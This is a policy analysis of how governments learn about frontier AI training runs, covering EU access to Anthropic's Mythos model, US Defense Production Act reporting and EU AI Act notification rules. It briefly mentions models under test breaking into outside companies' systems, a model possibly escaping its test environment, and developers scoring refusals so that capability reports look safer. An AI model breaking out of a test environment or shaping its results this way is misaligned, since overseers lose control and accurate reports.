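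Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing as the first EU body with access. But the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. The two sides also negotiated how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA had reason to care, since an agency that uses a company's model to search its networks for weaknesses may reveal them to the company.

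On 12 June, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using either version of the successor model (Mythos 5 and Fable 5), which led Anthropic to suspend both. Officials feared that users could get round the safeguards, Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. ENISA already had a meeting with the company scheduled for 18 June. On 1 July, a day after the restrictions ended, the Commission admitted that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations.

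On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). This was a newer model than the one that had caused the alarm in April. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA could use it only for defence and didn't have the latest version, Mythos 5.1.

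The Decoder blamed much of Europe's trouble on a lack of technical staff. UK AISI had £100 million in public money and more than 100 technical employees, and could pay above standard rates, while the AI Office had struggled to fill posts. This probably helped Britain get early access, but it doesn't explain why ENISA waited so long for Mythos. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had been offering the EU its models since May. The developer's willingness and the American order look like bigger causes, although ENISA may have been quicker with Astra because it had spent the summer preparing for Mythos. The August powers may also have helped, but the Commission hasn't said whether they did.

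### The warning each government had

The figures below are counted from Anthropic's first known contact with each government. Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5, in early June.

| Government | Warning before internal use | Warning before limited release | Warning before public version | First known testing or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | None known | At least 9 days | At least 10 weeks or so | By 21 April |
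| London | None known | Some, length secret | At least 9 weeks or so | Before 7 April |
| Brussels | None known | None known | About 8 weeks | By 10 September, on the successor |

EU officials weren't so far behind in days of notice. They could also read about the leak in *Fortune* 12 days before the limited release, and there is no public proof that Anthropic gave the US government as much warning. The big difference was that the British government had its own test results before or very soon after the announcement, while EU officials had to rely on what Anthropic and the British published.

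Defenders may have had longer than eight to ten weeks, because Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to an older, weaker model. That estimate would be too high if thieves had stolen Mythos Preview in March, or if a rival had released a similar model in May without safeguards.

The five months between the April announcement and ENISA's tests were long enough for the best AI models' cyber abilities to roughly double, at the rate UK AISI estimated in February. AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

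### Whether the developer's restraint was enough

One could conclude that formal notice was unnecessary. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, briefed officials and let outsiders test the model. The leaked draft shows that the company planned to help defenders first, before there was any public sign that a government had asked it to. Officials learned from Anthropic that browsers and operating systems had serious holes, which they could not have learned from notice of a training run.

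I would give this argument real weight if the question were only whether Anthropic behaved well in April.

The Mythos Preview case covers one company's decisions about one model, and even then the warning did not reach some people who needed it. CISA was briefed but couldn't use the model, and most European agencies had little or no contact with the company. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle such risks.

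Britain's experience in September is better evidence on this point than anything that happened in the spring. Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected American organisations could use the new version. The British government replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this may have been a single decision rather than a policy. Still, Britain had no right to insist on access in September, although it had the best access of any foreign government in April.

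This case doesn't prove that notice of training runs is the remedy, because Brussels most needed the model itself, and a right to test would have helped it more. But ENISA needed secure facilities and agreed terms before it could use the model, and it could have prepared much of that without knowing what the model could do. Talks about those arrangements only began in earnest after Anthropic's offer at the end of May. With notice during training, the Commission could have started them before April, provided that Anthropic was willing to talk.

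## Reporting under the Defense Production Act, 2023 to 2025

The United States began building an advance notice system well before Mythos Preview existed. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Section 4.2 required companies to tell the government about very large training runs, including planned ones. The Commerce Department collected this information once, in early 2024, and later proposed to collect it every quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before quarterly reporting had started.

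### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. Examples included models that made it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons and models that could automate cyberattacks. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

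Each company had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training, and about how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance for such tests, companies had to give their results on four subjects: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Officials would have had to rely on the developer's own testing, since section 4.2 gave them no access to the model.

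The order let Commerce set the technical thresholds and supplied interim ones. The interim threshold was 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer with 1,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could finish a run of 10^23 operations in about three days.

Owners of large computing clusters (groups of linked chips) also had to report, whether or not they trained models themselves. The interim threshold for a cluster in a single data centre was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at peak speed. Owners had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

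Each kind of report covers some cases that the other misses. A developer with 10,000 chips could spend most of a year on a 10^26-operation run, and would have to report the run but not the cluster. A company that owned 150,000 chips and reported no training plans would have to report the cluster, and officials could then ask what it was for.

A separate part of section 4.2 covered foreign developers who rented American chips. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. This part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the Defense Production Act.

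### Why the order relied on a law from 1950

An agency can usually impose rules on private companies only if Congress has authorised it to. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) traced the authority for AI reporting to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used the Act to give government orders priority at factories or to subsidise the production of scarce materials. Section 705 gives the president a more modest power to collect information from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as needed to administer the Act. It also lets the president inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony.

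A 2012 order had already delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS regularly uses it to survey industries that matter to the armed forces. Bullock noted that BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994.

The Defense Production Act required BIS to justify AI reporting by the needs of national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. In its 2024 proposal, BIS argued that military equipment would increasingly depend on large models, so the government had to know how many companies could build them, how reliable the models were and how well companies protected them from attack. Another of its several reasons, and the one closest to the idea of warning, was to prepare for hostile states or non-state groups using such models to develop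 weapons.

Section 705 allowed BIS to ask questions, but nothing in the reporting scheme let it delay a training run or restrict a model. An official alarmed by an answer would have needed some other power to act on it.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting requirement. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Three days later, Boak (2024) reported the new requirement for the Associated Press in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

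This survey is the part of the scheme that BIS certainly carried out. It was a single round of questions, so a company that decided on a new training run a month after answering had no fixed date for reporting it. BIS could send the survey only to companies it already knew about, so it was a poor way to discover unexpected developers.

It is much less clear how the government used the answers. BIS confirmed in September 2024 that the survey had collected information covering section 4.2, but it didn't give the number of respondents or mention any decision based on the answers. It planned to use the answers as a baseline, so that companies that had answered in full would later report only changes. In the same document, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide, given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers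 less than eight months earlier. BIS may have kept it vague on purpose, since the Act forbids it to publish survey answers unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defence.

### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS proposed regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and took comments for a month. The proposal covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, the foreign branches of those companies, and anyone located in the United States. It did not cover foreign companies training models abroad.

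BIS kept the line for general models and changed some of the others:

| | Interim terms of the 2023 order | Proposed rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological-sequence models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second, in one data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |
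| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

Dropping the single-site condition made sense, because a developer might otherwise avoid reporting by spreading its chips over neighbouring buildings. The proposal also resolved an inconsistency in the order, which required companies to report planned training but set an interim threshold that referred to a model that "was trained" with a certain amount of compute. Under the proposed rule, a company would have to notify BIS if it was conducting a run above the threshold or planned to within six months. It would also have to report a large cluster up to six months before acquiring it, which could give officials a hint of a coming run before the developer had planned it in detail.

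Each quarter, a company would email BIS to report any relevant activities, and BIS would reply with questions. These had to cover the subjects listed in the order, but BIS could add others. The company had 30 days to answer. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct it, and BIS could send it back again. If BIS needed clarification, the company had 7 days to provide it but could ask for more time. A company whose activities stopped still had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

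Bullock pointed out that companies had already promised voluntarily to share some safety information, but could choose what to share and when. This rule would have been legally enforceable, with civil and criminal penalties. But the maximum fine for refusing to provide information under the Defense Production Act is only $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That is negligible to a company spending heavily on a frontier run, so compliance would have depended on the threat of prosecution and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

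### How much notice the calendar gave

Notifications were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each had to cover plans for the following six months. In BIS's example, a notification due on 15 April should include everything planned until 15 October.

Suppose a developer decides a year in advance to start a run on 15 October. That is the last day of the April window, so BIS learns of the run on 15 April, 183 days before it starts. If the developer moves the start to 16 October, the run falls outside that window, and the developer does not have to report it until the July notification, 93 days before the start. The notice for any run planned this far ahead falls roughly between these two figures, and averages about four and a half months if start dates are spread evenly over the year.

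The preamble to the proposal counted the six months from the end of the quarter instead of the notification date. On that reading, the April notification would cover only the period to 30 September, and the notice would shrink to between two and a half and five and a half months. The example in the text of the rule supports the longer period.

Reporting was weakest for runs decided on shortly before they began. If a developer decided on a run and began it on 16 April, the day after a notification date, it didn't have to tell BIS until 15 July, 90 days after the run began. On the first section's hypothetical timeline, with its 29-day run, pre-training would have been over for two months by then, and the model would have been public for three days.

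How often this would have happened depends on how far ahead developers plan. If a developer plans a run more than about three months ahead, at least one notification date falls between the decision and the start. If it plans one month ahead, the chance is about one in three, and otherwise BIS would learn of the run up to two months after it started. Companies have to set aside chips for a large run, so they rarely decide on one at short notice. But they may settle its exact size and date late, and a company unsure whether a run would pass 10^26 could persuade itself that it didn't yet have a plan to report.

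The notification would also have contained little beyond the existence of the plan, and the useful details would have come in the company's answers to BIS's questions. BIS set itself no deadline for sending those questions. Even if it sent them on the day of the notification and reviewed every reply on the day it arrived, a company that used all its allotted time would take 51 days: 30 to answer, 14 for one correction and 7 for one clarification.

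| Run | Notification | Answers complete, at BIS's fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Long planned, starts 15 October | 15 April, 183 days before the start | 5 June, 132 days before |
| Long planned, starts 16 October | 15 July, 93 days before the start | 4 September, 42 days before |
| Decided and begun on 16 April | 15 July, 90 days after the start | 4 September, 141 days after |

If a run was planned well in advance, officials could have had the full answers at least six weeks before training began, far earlier than any government is known to have heard of Mythos Preview.

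Quarterly reporting was less suited to test results. If a company notified BIS on 15 July and answered its questions by 14 August, red-team results obtained on 15 August might not reach BIS until the next set of answers in mid-November. By then the model could have been on sale for months. BIS could have asked an extra question in the meantime, but only if it had a reason to.

### The objections

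Critics mainly objected that Biden had used an emergency law in peacetime. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that the Act should not be used outside emergencies for purposes with no direct link to defence production. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, noted that Biden had used a Cold War law to require AI reporting, although his order was also motivated by worries about discrimination and job losses. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar objection when he renewed the Act in 1992, saying that peacetime data collection under section 705 would intrude on the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses.

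Bullock thought the complaint was politically reasonable but legally weak. Congress had widened the Act's definition of national defence several times, and presidents of both parties had used the Act for non-military purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS had usually carried out one-off surveys under section 705, but the text does not forbid continuous ones. Bullock quoted Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who had predicted "challenge and controversy" over using the section for AI but also considered its authority strong.

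Bullock seems to have the stronger argument on the text of the Act. The Mercatus point is stronger against other parts of Biden's long order than against section 4.2, which covered weapons, hacking and the theft of models, not discrimination or jobs. But critics could fairly say that Congress had never considered whether AI developers should report their training runs. Bullock didn't really dispute this, and wrote that in an ideal world Congress would pass a law requiring such reports. He also expected that any lawsuit would have to come from a company that had to report, and none seemed inclined to sue.

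According to Bullock's summary of the companies' comments, Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of four times, allow more time for answers, adjust some definitions and handle the information securely. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting itself, and Bullock found no fundamental objection from their competitors either.

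Anthropic's request for fewer reports would have removed much of the warning unless BIS had also lengthened the period each report covered. With notifications on 15 April and 15 October, each covering the next six months, BIS might not learn until 15 October of a run starting the next day. A developer that decided on a run after filing could be almost six months into it before it had to report. BIS could have restored the three-month minimum notice for long-planned runs by making each notification cover nine months, but that would not have helped with runs decided on after filing.

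The reporting burden doesn't seem like a serious problem. BIS estimated that all companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one employee's time. The deadlines were more open to criticism. Seven days is short for a technical question that several teams have to answer, and the proposal mentioned extensions only for clarifications.

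Secrecy is a harder problem. To comply fully, developers would have had to describe how they protected their weights, and cluster owners would have had to give locations. A single government office would then have held details of the security of every leading American AI company. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Act's confidentiality rule would have stopped officials from publishing the information, but it would not have stopped foreign spies from stealing it. BIS proposed that companies send their notifications by ordinary email, so Anthropic's request for secure handling was reasonable. An obvious remedy would be to separate the short notice that a run is planned, which provides most of the warning, from the description of security measures, which officials could inspect at the company without keeping a copy.

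OpenAI also wanted BIS to use the information solely to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", a phrase from section 4.2. It had some reason to ask, because the proposed rule let BIS question companies about anything that bore on national security. Bullock saw this breadth as an advantage, since officials can't know in advance what they will need to ask about new models. Both are right, and the conflict is difficult to avoid in any system of advance notice. Companies will tell officials more if they know how the information can be used, but limits on its use could keep officials from acting on a warning.

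### Revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The word "harmful" shows the new administration's opinion of Biden's order, but it applied to many measures and isn't an argument against notice of training runs. Prominent Republicans had called the use of the Defense Production Act unlawful since 2023, so that objection may have contributed.

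BIS closed its comment period on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the revocation. Bullock had expected it to adopt an amended version of the rule soon unless the next administration changed course. There is no public sign that BIS adopted the rule or formally withdrew it. Even if BIS had finished the rule by the end of 2024, the first notifications would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before the revocation.

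It is also unclear what happened to the survey answers. Revoking Biden's order didn't by itself make them public, because the confidentiality rule comes from the Act. By 2025 the answers were a year old, and officials would have learned little about the models then in training from a list of the runs that companies had planned in early 2024.

The Commerce Department was developing both kinds of warning at the same time. BIS proposed the reporting rule about two weeks after the first testing agreements. Those agreements, which required only the consent of two companies, continued under the next president, but quarterly reporting depended on an executive order that he disliked.

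### What remains of the power

Trump revoked the instruction to collect reports but left the law that authorized it in place. As long as section 705 is in force, a president could order AI reporting again without asking Congress. Commerce could probably also send another mandatory survey under the authority it has held since 2012.

The Trump administration has shown some interest in the Act. In February 2026 it came up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Trump said in September that the Act and other national security laws already gave the government the power to rein in threats from AI. Experts warned that such laws were untested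 on frontier models. The Act's stronger powers are untested in this way, but BIS used the power to demand information in January 2024, and companies had to answer. So far the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, including its order of June 2026.

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950. *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the few sections that don't expire, and section 705, the authority for the reporting, isn't among them. The Act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it in November with a new expiry date of 30 January 2026. In December it moved the date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). If quarterly reporting had still existed, the notification due on 15 October 2025 would have fallen in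 the gap, and a company could have argued that BIS had no authority to demand it.

The latest extension is part of a stopgap budget law, which Trump signed on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The law moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's text of the bill, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trapnell reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) that on 30 November Congress still hadn't agreed on what would follow. Lawmakers expected another temporary budget lasting until February or March. If they pass one without extending the Act, the power to demand reports will lapse again.

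The DPA Modernization Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a subcommittee of officials to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defence. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, the Congressional Research Service found. The Research Service's overview of the bill includes no duty to report training runs, so even if it passes, a president or Commerce secretary would still have to decide to ask for reports.

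## Notification under the EU AI Act

The American reporting requirement ended when the executive order that created it was revoked. The European Union requires advance notice by statute, under the AI Act of 2024, which a new Commission cannot revoke on its own. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it since 2 August 2026. The Commission is therefore entitled to earlier warning than the American or British government. How much earlier depends on when a developer "knows" that a run will be large enough to report, and on whether the duty covers a model that isn't on sale yet. The Act is unclear on both points.

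### The duty in Articles 51 and 52

The Act puts its heaviest duties on systemic-risk models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can check that before the model exists, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models.

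The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This lets it regulate a dangerous model below the threshold, but it has to find out about the model first.

Under the current text of Article 52, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger makes this a form of advance notice. Recital 112, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, justifies this trigger on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate compute ahead of time, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. A recital helps courts interpret an article but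 creates no duty by itself.

A developer must inform the Commission but doesn't need permission to start or continue the run. If it fails to notify, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $10,000 under the Defense Production Act.

### An estimate before training starts

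The Act doesn't define when it "becomes known" that a model will pass the threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines tie that moment to the estimate of total compute that developers should make before pre-training. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it is below, the developer should track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

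Developers should generally count towards the total all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, post-training and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out the compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate.

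So a developer has to forecast how much compute post-training will use before pre-training begins, and such plans change. Suppose it expects to use 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^24 for post-training. The total is 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, so it doesn't have to notify anyone. Reinforcement learning then works better than expected, and the developer doubles its post-training compute to 4 × 10^24. The new total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the threshold, but the developer may realise this only in the last weeks of development, when its staff may already be using the model.

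The permitted error of 30% has a similar effect. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is acceptable even if the true figure turns out to be 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission therefore can't count on early notice of models this close to the threshold, even from a careful and honest company. This matters less for the largest runs, which exceed the threshold many times over.

Only compute currently triggers the duty to notify. The Commission can add benchmarks or other indicators through secondary legislation. Until it does, under the guidelines, a developer that expects to match the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't have to report that.

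### What the notice contains

Developers notify by contacting the AI Office, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's page. The Commission expects two things in particular:

- the estimated compute, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25
- a description of how the developer estimated it, including any approximations

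The guidelines don't list the run's start date, length or location, or the planned release date. They also don't list expected capabilities, plans for internal use or the security of the weights. An official who receives the figure 5.0 × 10^26 can tell that a named company is building a very large model and can compare it with the company's earlier ones, but can't tell whether it will be finished in two months or ten.

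The description of the method might fill some of these gaps. A developer can estimate compute from its use of chips or from the design of the model. A full description of the first method would reveal roughly how many chips the developer plans to use and for how long. The second would reveal the number of parameters and training tokens, but no dates. The developer chooses the method, and the guidelines call for a description of the approach, but it isn't clear that this must include every figure used.

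A developer that argues its model poses no systemic risk, despite passing the threshold, has to provide more information. It should give the results it expects on standard tests, for example by extrapolating from smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers these arguments. A promise of good safeguards doesn't count as an argument, because a model with safeguards still has the underlying capabilities.

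Oddly, this means the Commission learns most about models that their developers consider unremarkable. A company that accepts it is building one of the world's most capable models can send just a number and a paragraph.

The notification that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have contained little more than the EU's, but mandatory questions would have followed it. The European Commission has had a similar power to demand information since August 2026, though it doesn't have to use it each time a notice arrives. The value of a notice therefore depends a good deal on whether an official asks for more information.

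### Two runs of 90 days

The date of the notice depends on whether the developer acts on its estimate or waits until the computation has passed 10^25 FLOP. For example, two developers might each pre-train a model for 90 days at a constant rate, using H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. A run totaling 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 160,000 chips, and one totaling 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,900.

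At a constant rate, each run passes the threshold when it has completed the same fraction of its days as of its compute:

days until crossing = 90 × (10^25 ÷ total compute)

The larger run crosses the threshold after 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 days, so a developer that waited until then would have to notify the Commission by about day 16. The smaller run crosses it on day 75, which makes the deadline about day 89, one day before pre-training ends. If a 90-day run used less than about 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP in total, pre-training could end before the notice was due.

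| When the two weeks begin | Deadline for the 5 × 10^26 run | Deadline for the 1.2 × 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|
| When the run crosses the threshold | Day 16 | Day 89 |
| Estimate finished on the day the run starts | Day 14 | Day 14 |
| Estimate finished 30 days earlier | Day −16 | Day −16 |
| Estimate finished 90 days earlier | Day −76 | Day −76 |

If the developer makes its estimate on the first day of training, the deadline comes 75 days earlier for the smaller run but only two days earlier for the larger one. For very large runs, which matter most here, the guidelines help only if the developer makes its estimate well before training starts, and the Commission sets no minimum interval between the estimate and the start. A developer that finished its estimate the day before the run could send its notice almost two weeks into training and say that it had followed the guidelines.

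That defence would be weak for the larger run. A company that sets aside 160,000 chips for three months doesn't need a careful calculation to know that its run will pass a threshold one-fiftieth its size. On a natural reading of Article 52, this "becomes known" when the company commits the chips, which may be months before training. The Commission could make that argument from the Act and recital 112 alone, but the guidelines would be more useful if they included it.

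The proposed American rule would have given at least three months' notice of a training run planned far ahead, while a European notice can lawfully arrive after the run starts. But for runs begun at short notice, the American rule's fixed reporting dates would have left a gap of up to 90 days, compared with a European limit of 14 days.

### Models that are not on the market

The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, though the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer could therefore refuse to estimate its compute before the run and wait to see whether the Commission took it to court. But the Act itself requires a developer to notify once it knows the threshold will be met, so the dispute would be limited to when the developer knew.

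The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is a bigger obstacle because it excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Every model in pre-training is still in development and not yet on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this exclusion and two other definitions together make release a condition of the duties and leave a gap for unreleased models. The duties apply to a "provider", defined as a company that places a model on the market under its own name, and placing on the market means supplying the model in the EU for the first time.

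The Commission takes a broader view. It told the journalist Joana Soares that developers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, September 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks the Commission has the powers it needs, but that the AI Office lacks political backing and resources.

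Other lawyers are doubtful. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The issue became urgent in the summer, when models under test broke into outside companies' systems. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises that interview and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus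 escaping from a laboratory.

The official was talking about security incidents, and it isn't clear whether the remark also applies to late notices. If it does, the Commission believes duties begin with pre-training but will not enforce them until the model is released or causes damage outside the company. It could still punish a late notice afterwards, which would give developers a reason to report on time, but only for models they expect to release.

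The Commission has the better argument wherever a developer plans to sell the model in the EU. If the research exclusion removed every model in development from the Act, it would be hard to explain why lawmakers asked for notice once a developer knows that a model will meet the condition, or why recital 112 refers to what developers can know before training ends. But for models that a developer intends to keep for itself, the critics are more persuasive, and the Commission's own wording supports them. In its guidelines, the Commission expected notice from companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market", and its questions and answers also refer to models "to be placed on the EU market".

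This makes the duty depend on a company's intentions. When training starts, a developer can honestly say that it hasn't decided whether to release the model, or whether to release it in Europe. Anthropic, for example, held Mythos Preview back from general sale. Under the guidelines, heavy internal use can sometimes count as placing a model on the market, but such use happens after the model exists, so it can't establish that a notice was due before training.

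### One notice for several releases

Developers often build a series of products on one pre-training run. The Commission treats everything the same company does to the model after that run starts, before or after the first release, as part of a single model's lifecycle. It chose this broad approach because developers merge, compress and retrain models so often that it is difficult to say where one ends and another begins.

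Suppose a developer starts a training run in January and notifies the Commission that month. It releases the model in June, a version with more reinforcement learning in October, and a much stronger version the following March. The developer could sell all three under different names after that single notice, because the guidelines don't require it to notify the Commission again when a later version becomes more capable. If the March version is the first that can break into a bank's computer systems, the Commission will have received its last notice fourteen months earlier.

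The rule is much stricter for outside companies. If one modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission regards that company as the provider of a new systemic-risk model, and the company must send its own notice. For example, if a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an outside company that uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further has to notify the Commission, while the original developer, on this reading, could use five times as much on the same model without having to notify.

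There is a reasonable case for the single-model approach. A company can't escape its duties by giving an updated model a new name, and it must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use. Requiring a notice for every version would also give the AI Office too much paperwork. But the Office could ask for a short update when post-training compute passes some multiple of the original estimate, which would take the developer about an hour.

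Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such a model's entire life. Under the single-model approach, even a version released in 2026 would seem to get the later deadline if it was built on an older model's pre-training run. Developers rarely disclose which of their products share a run, so it is unknown how many current models benefit.

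### What the Code of Practice adds

Much of what the notice leaves out appears in documents that developers send under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. A summary by the law firm Steptoe lists two main documents. A Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages severe risks in general. A Safety and Security Model Report covers a particular model. The company must submit this report to the AI Office before placing the model on the market, then keep it up to date.

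| Stage | What the AI Office should receive |
|---|---|
| Around the start of pre-training | Compute estimate and method |
| Pre-training and post-training | Reports of serious incidents, and answers to any questions it asks |
| Before release in the EU | Model Report |
| After release | Updated Model Report, and reports of serious incidents |

The Framework isn't in the table because it concerns the company rather than a particular training run. An official may have had it on file for a year before a given run begins.

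Officials would learn what a model can do and how the developer has tried to make it safe from the Model Report, which the developer writes. The report comes much closer in time to pre-release testing than to advance notice. The Act doesn't provide for routine progress reports during the months of training between the notice and the Model Report. The Commission says the AI Office encourages "close informal cooperation" with developers during training. Those conversations could easily be more informative than the notice, but outsiders don't know how often they happen.

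Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, identifies a different weakness in the Code, which specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but largely lets them decide what is relevant. A company can therefore comply while disclosing little. Her example is OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. That choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a score that looks much safer. She wants the AI Office to publish its own list of the points at which developers make such judgments, so that officials can compare companies' answers.

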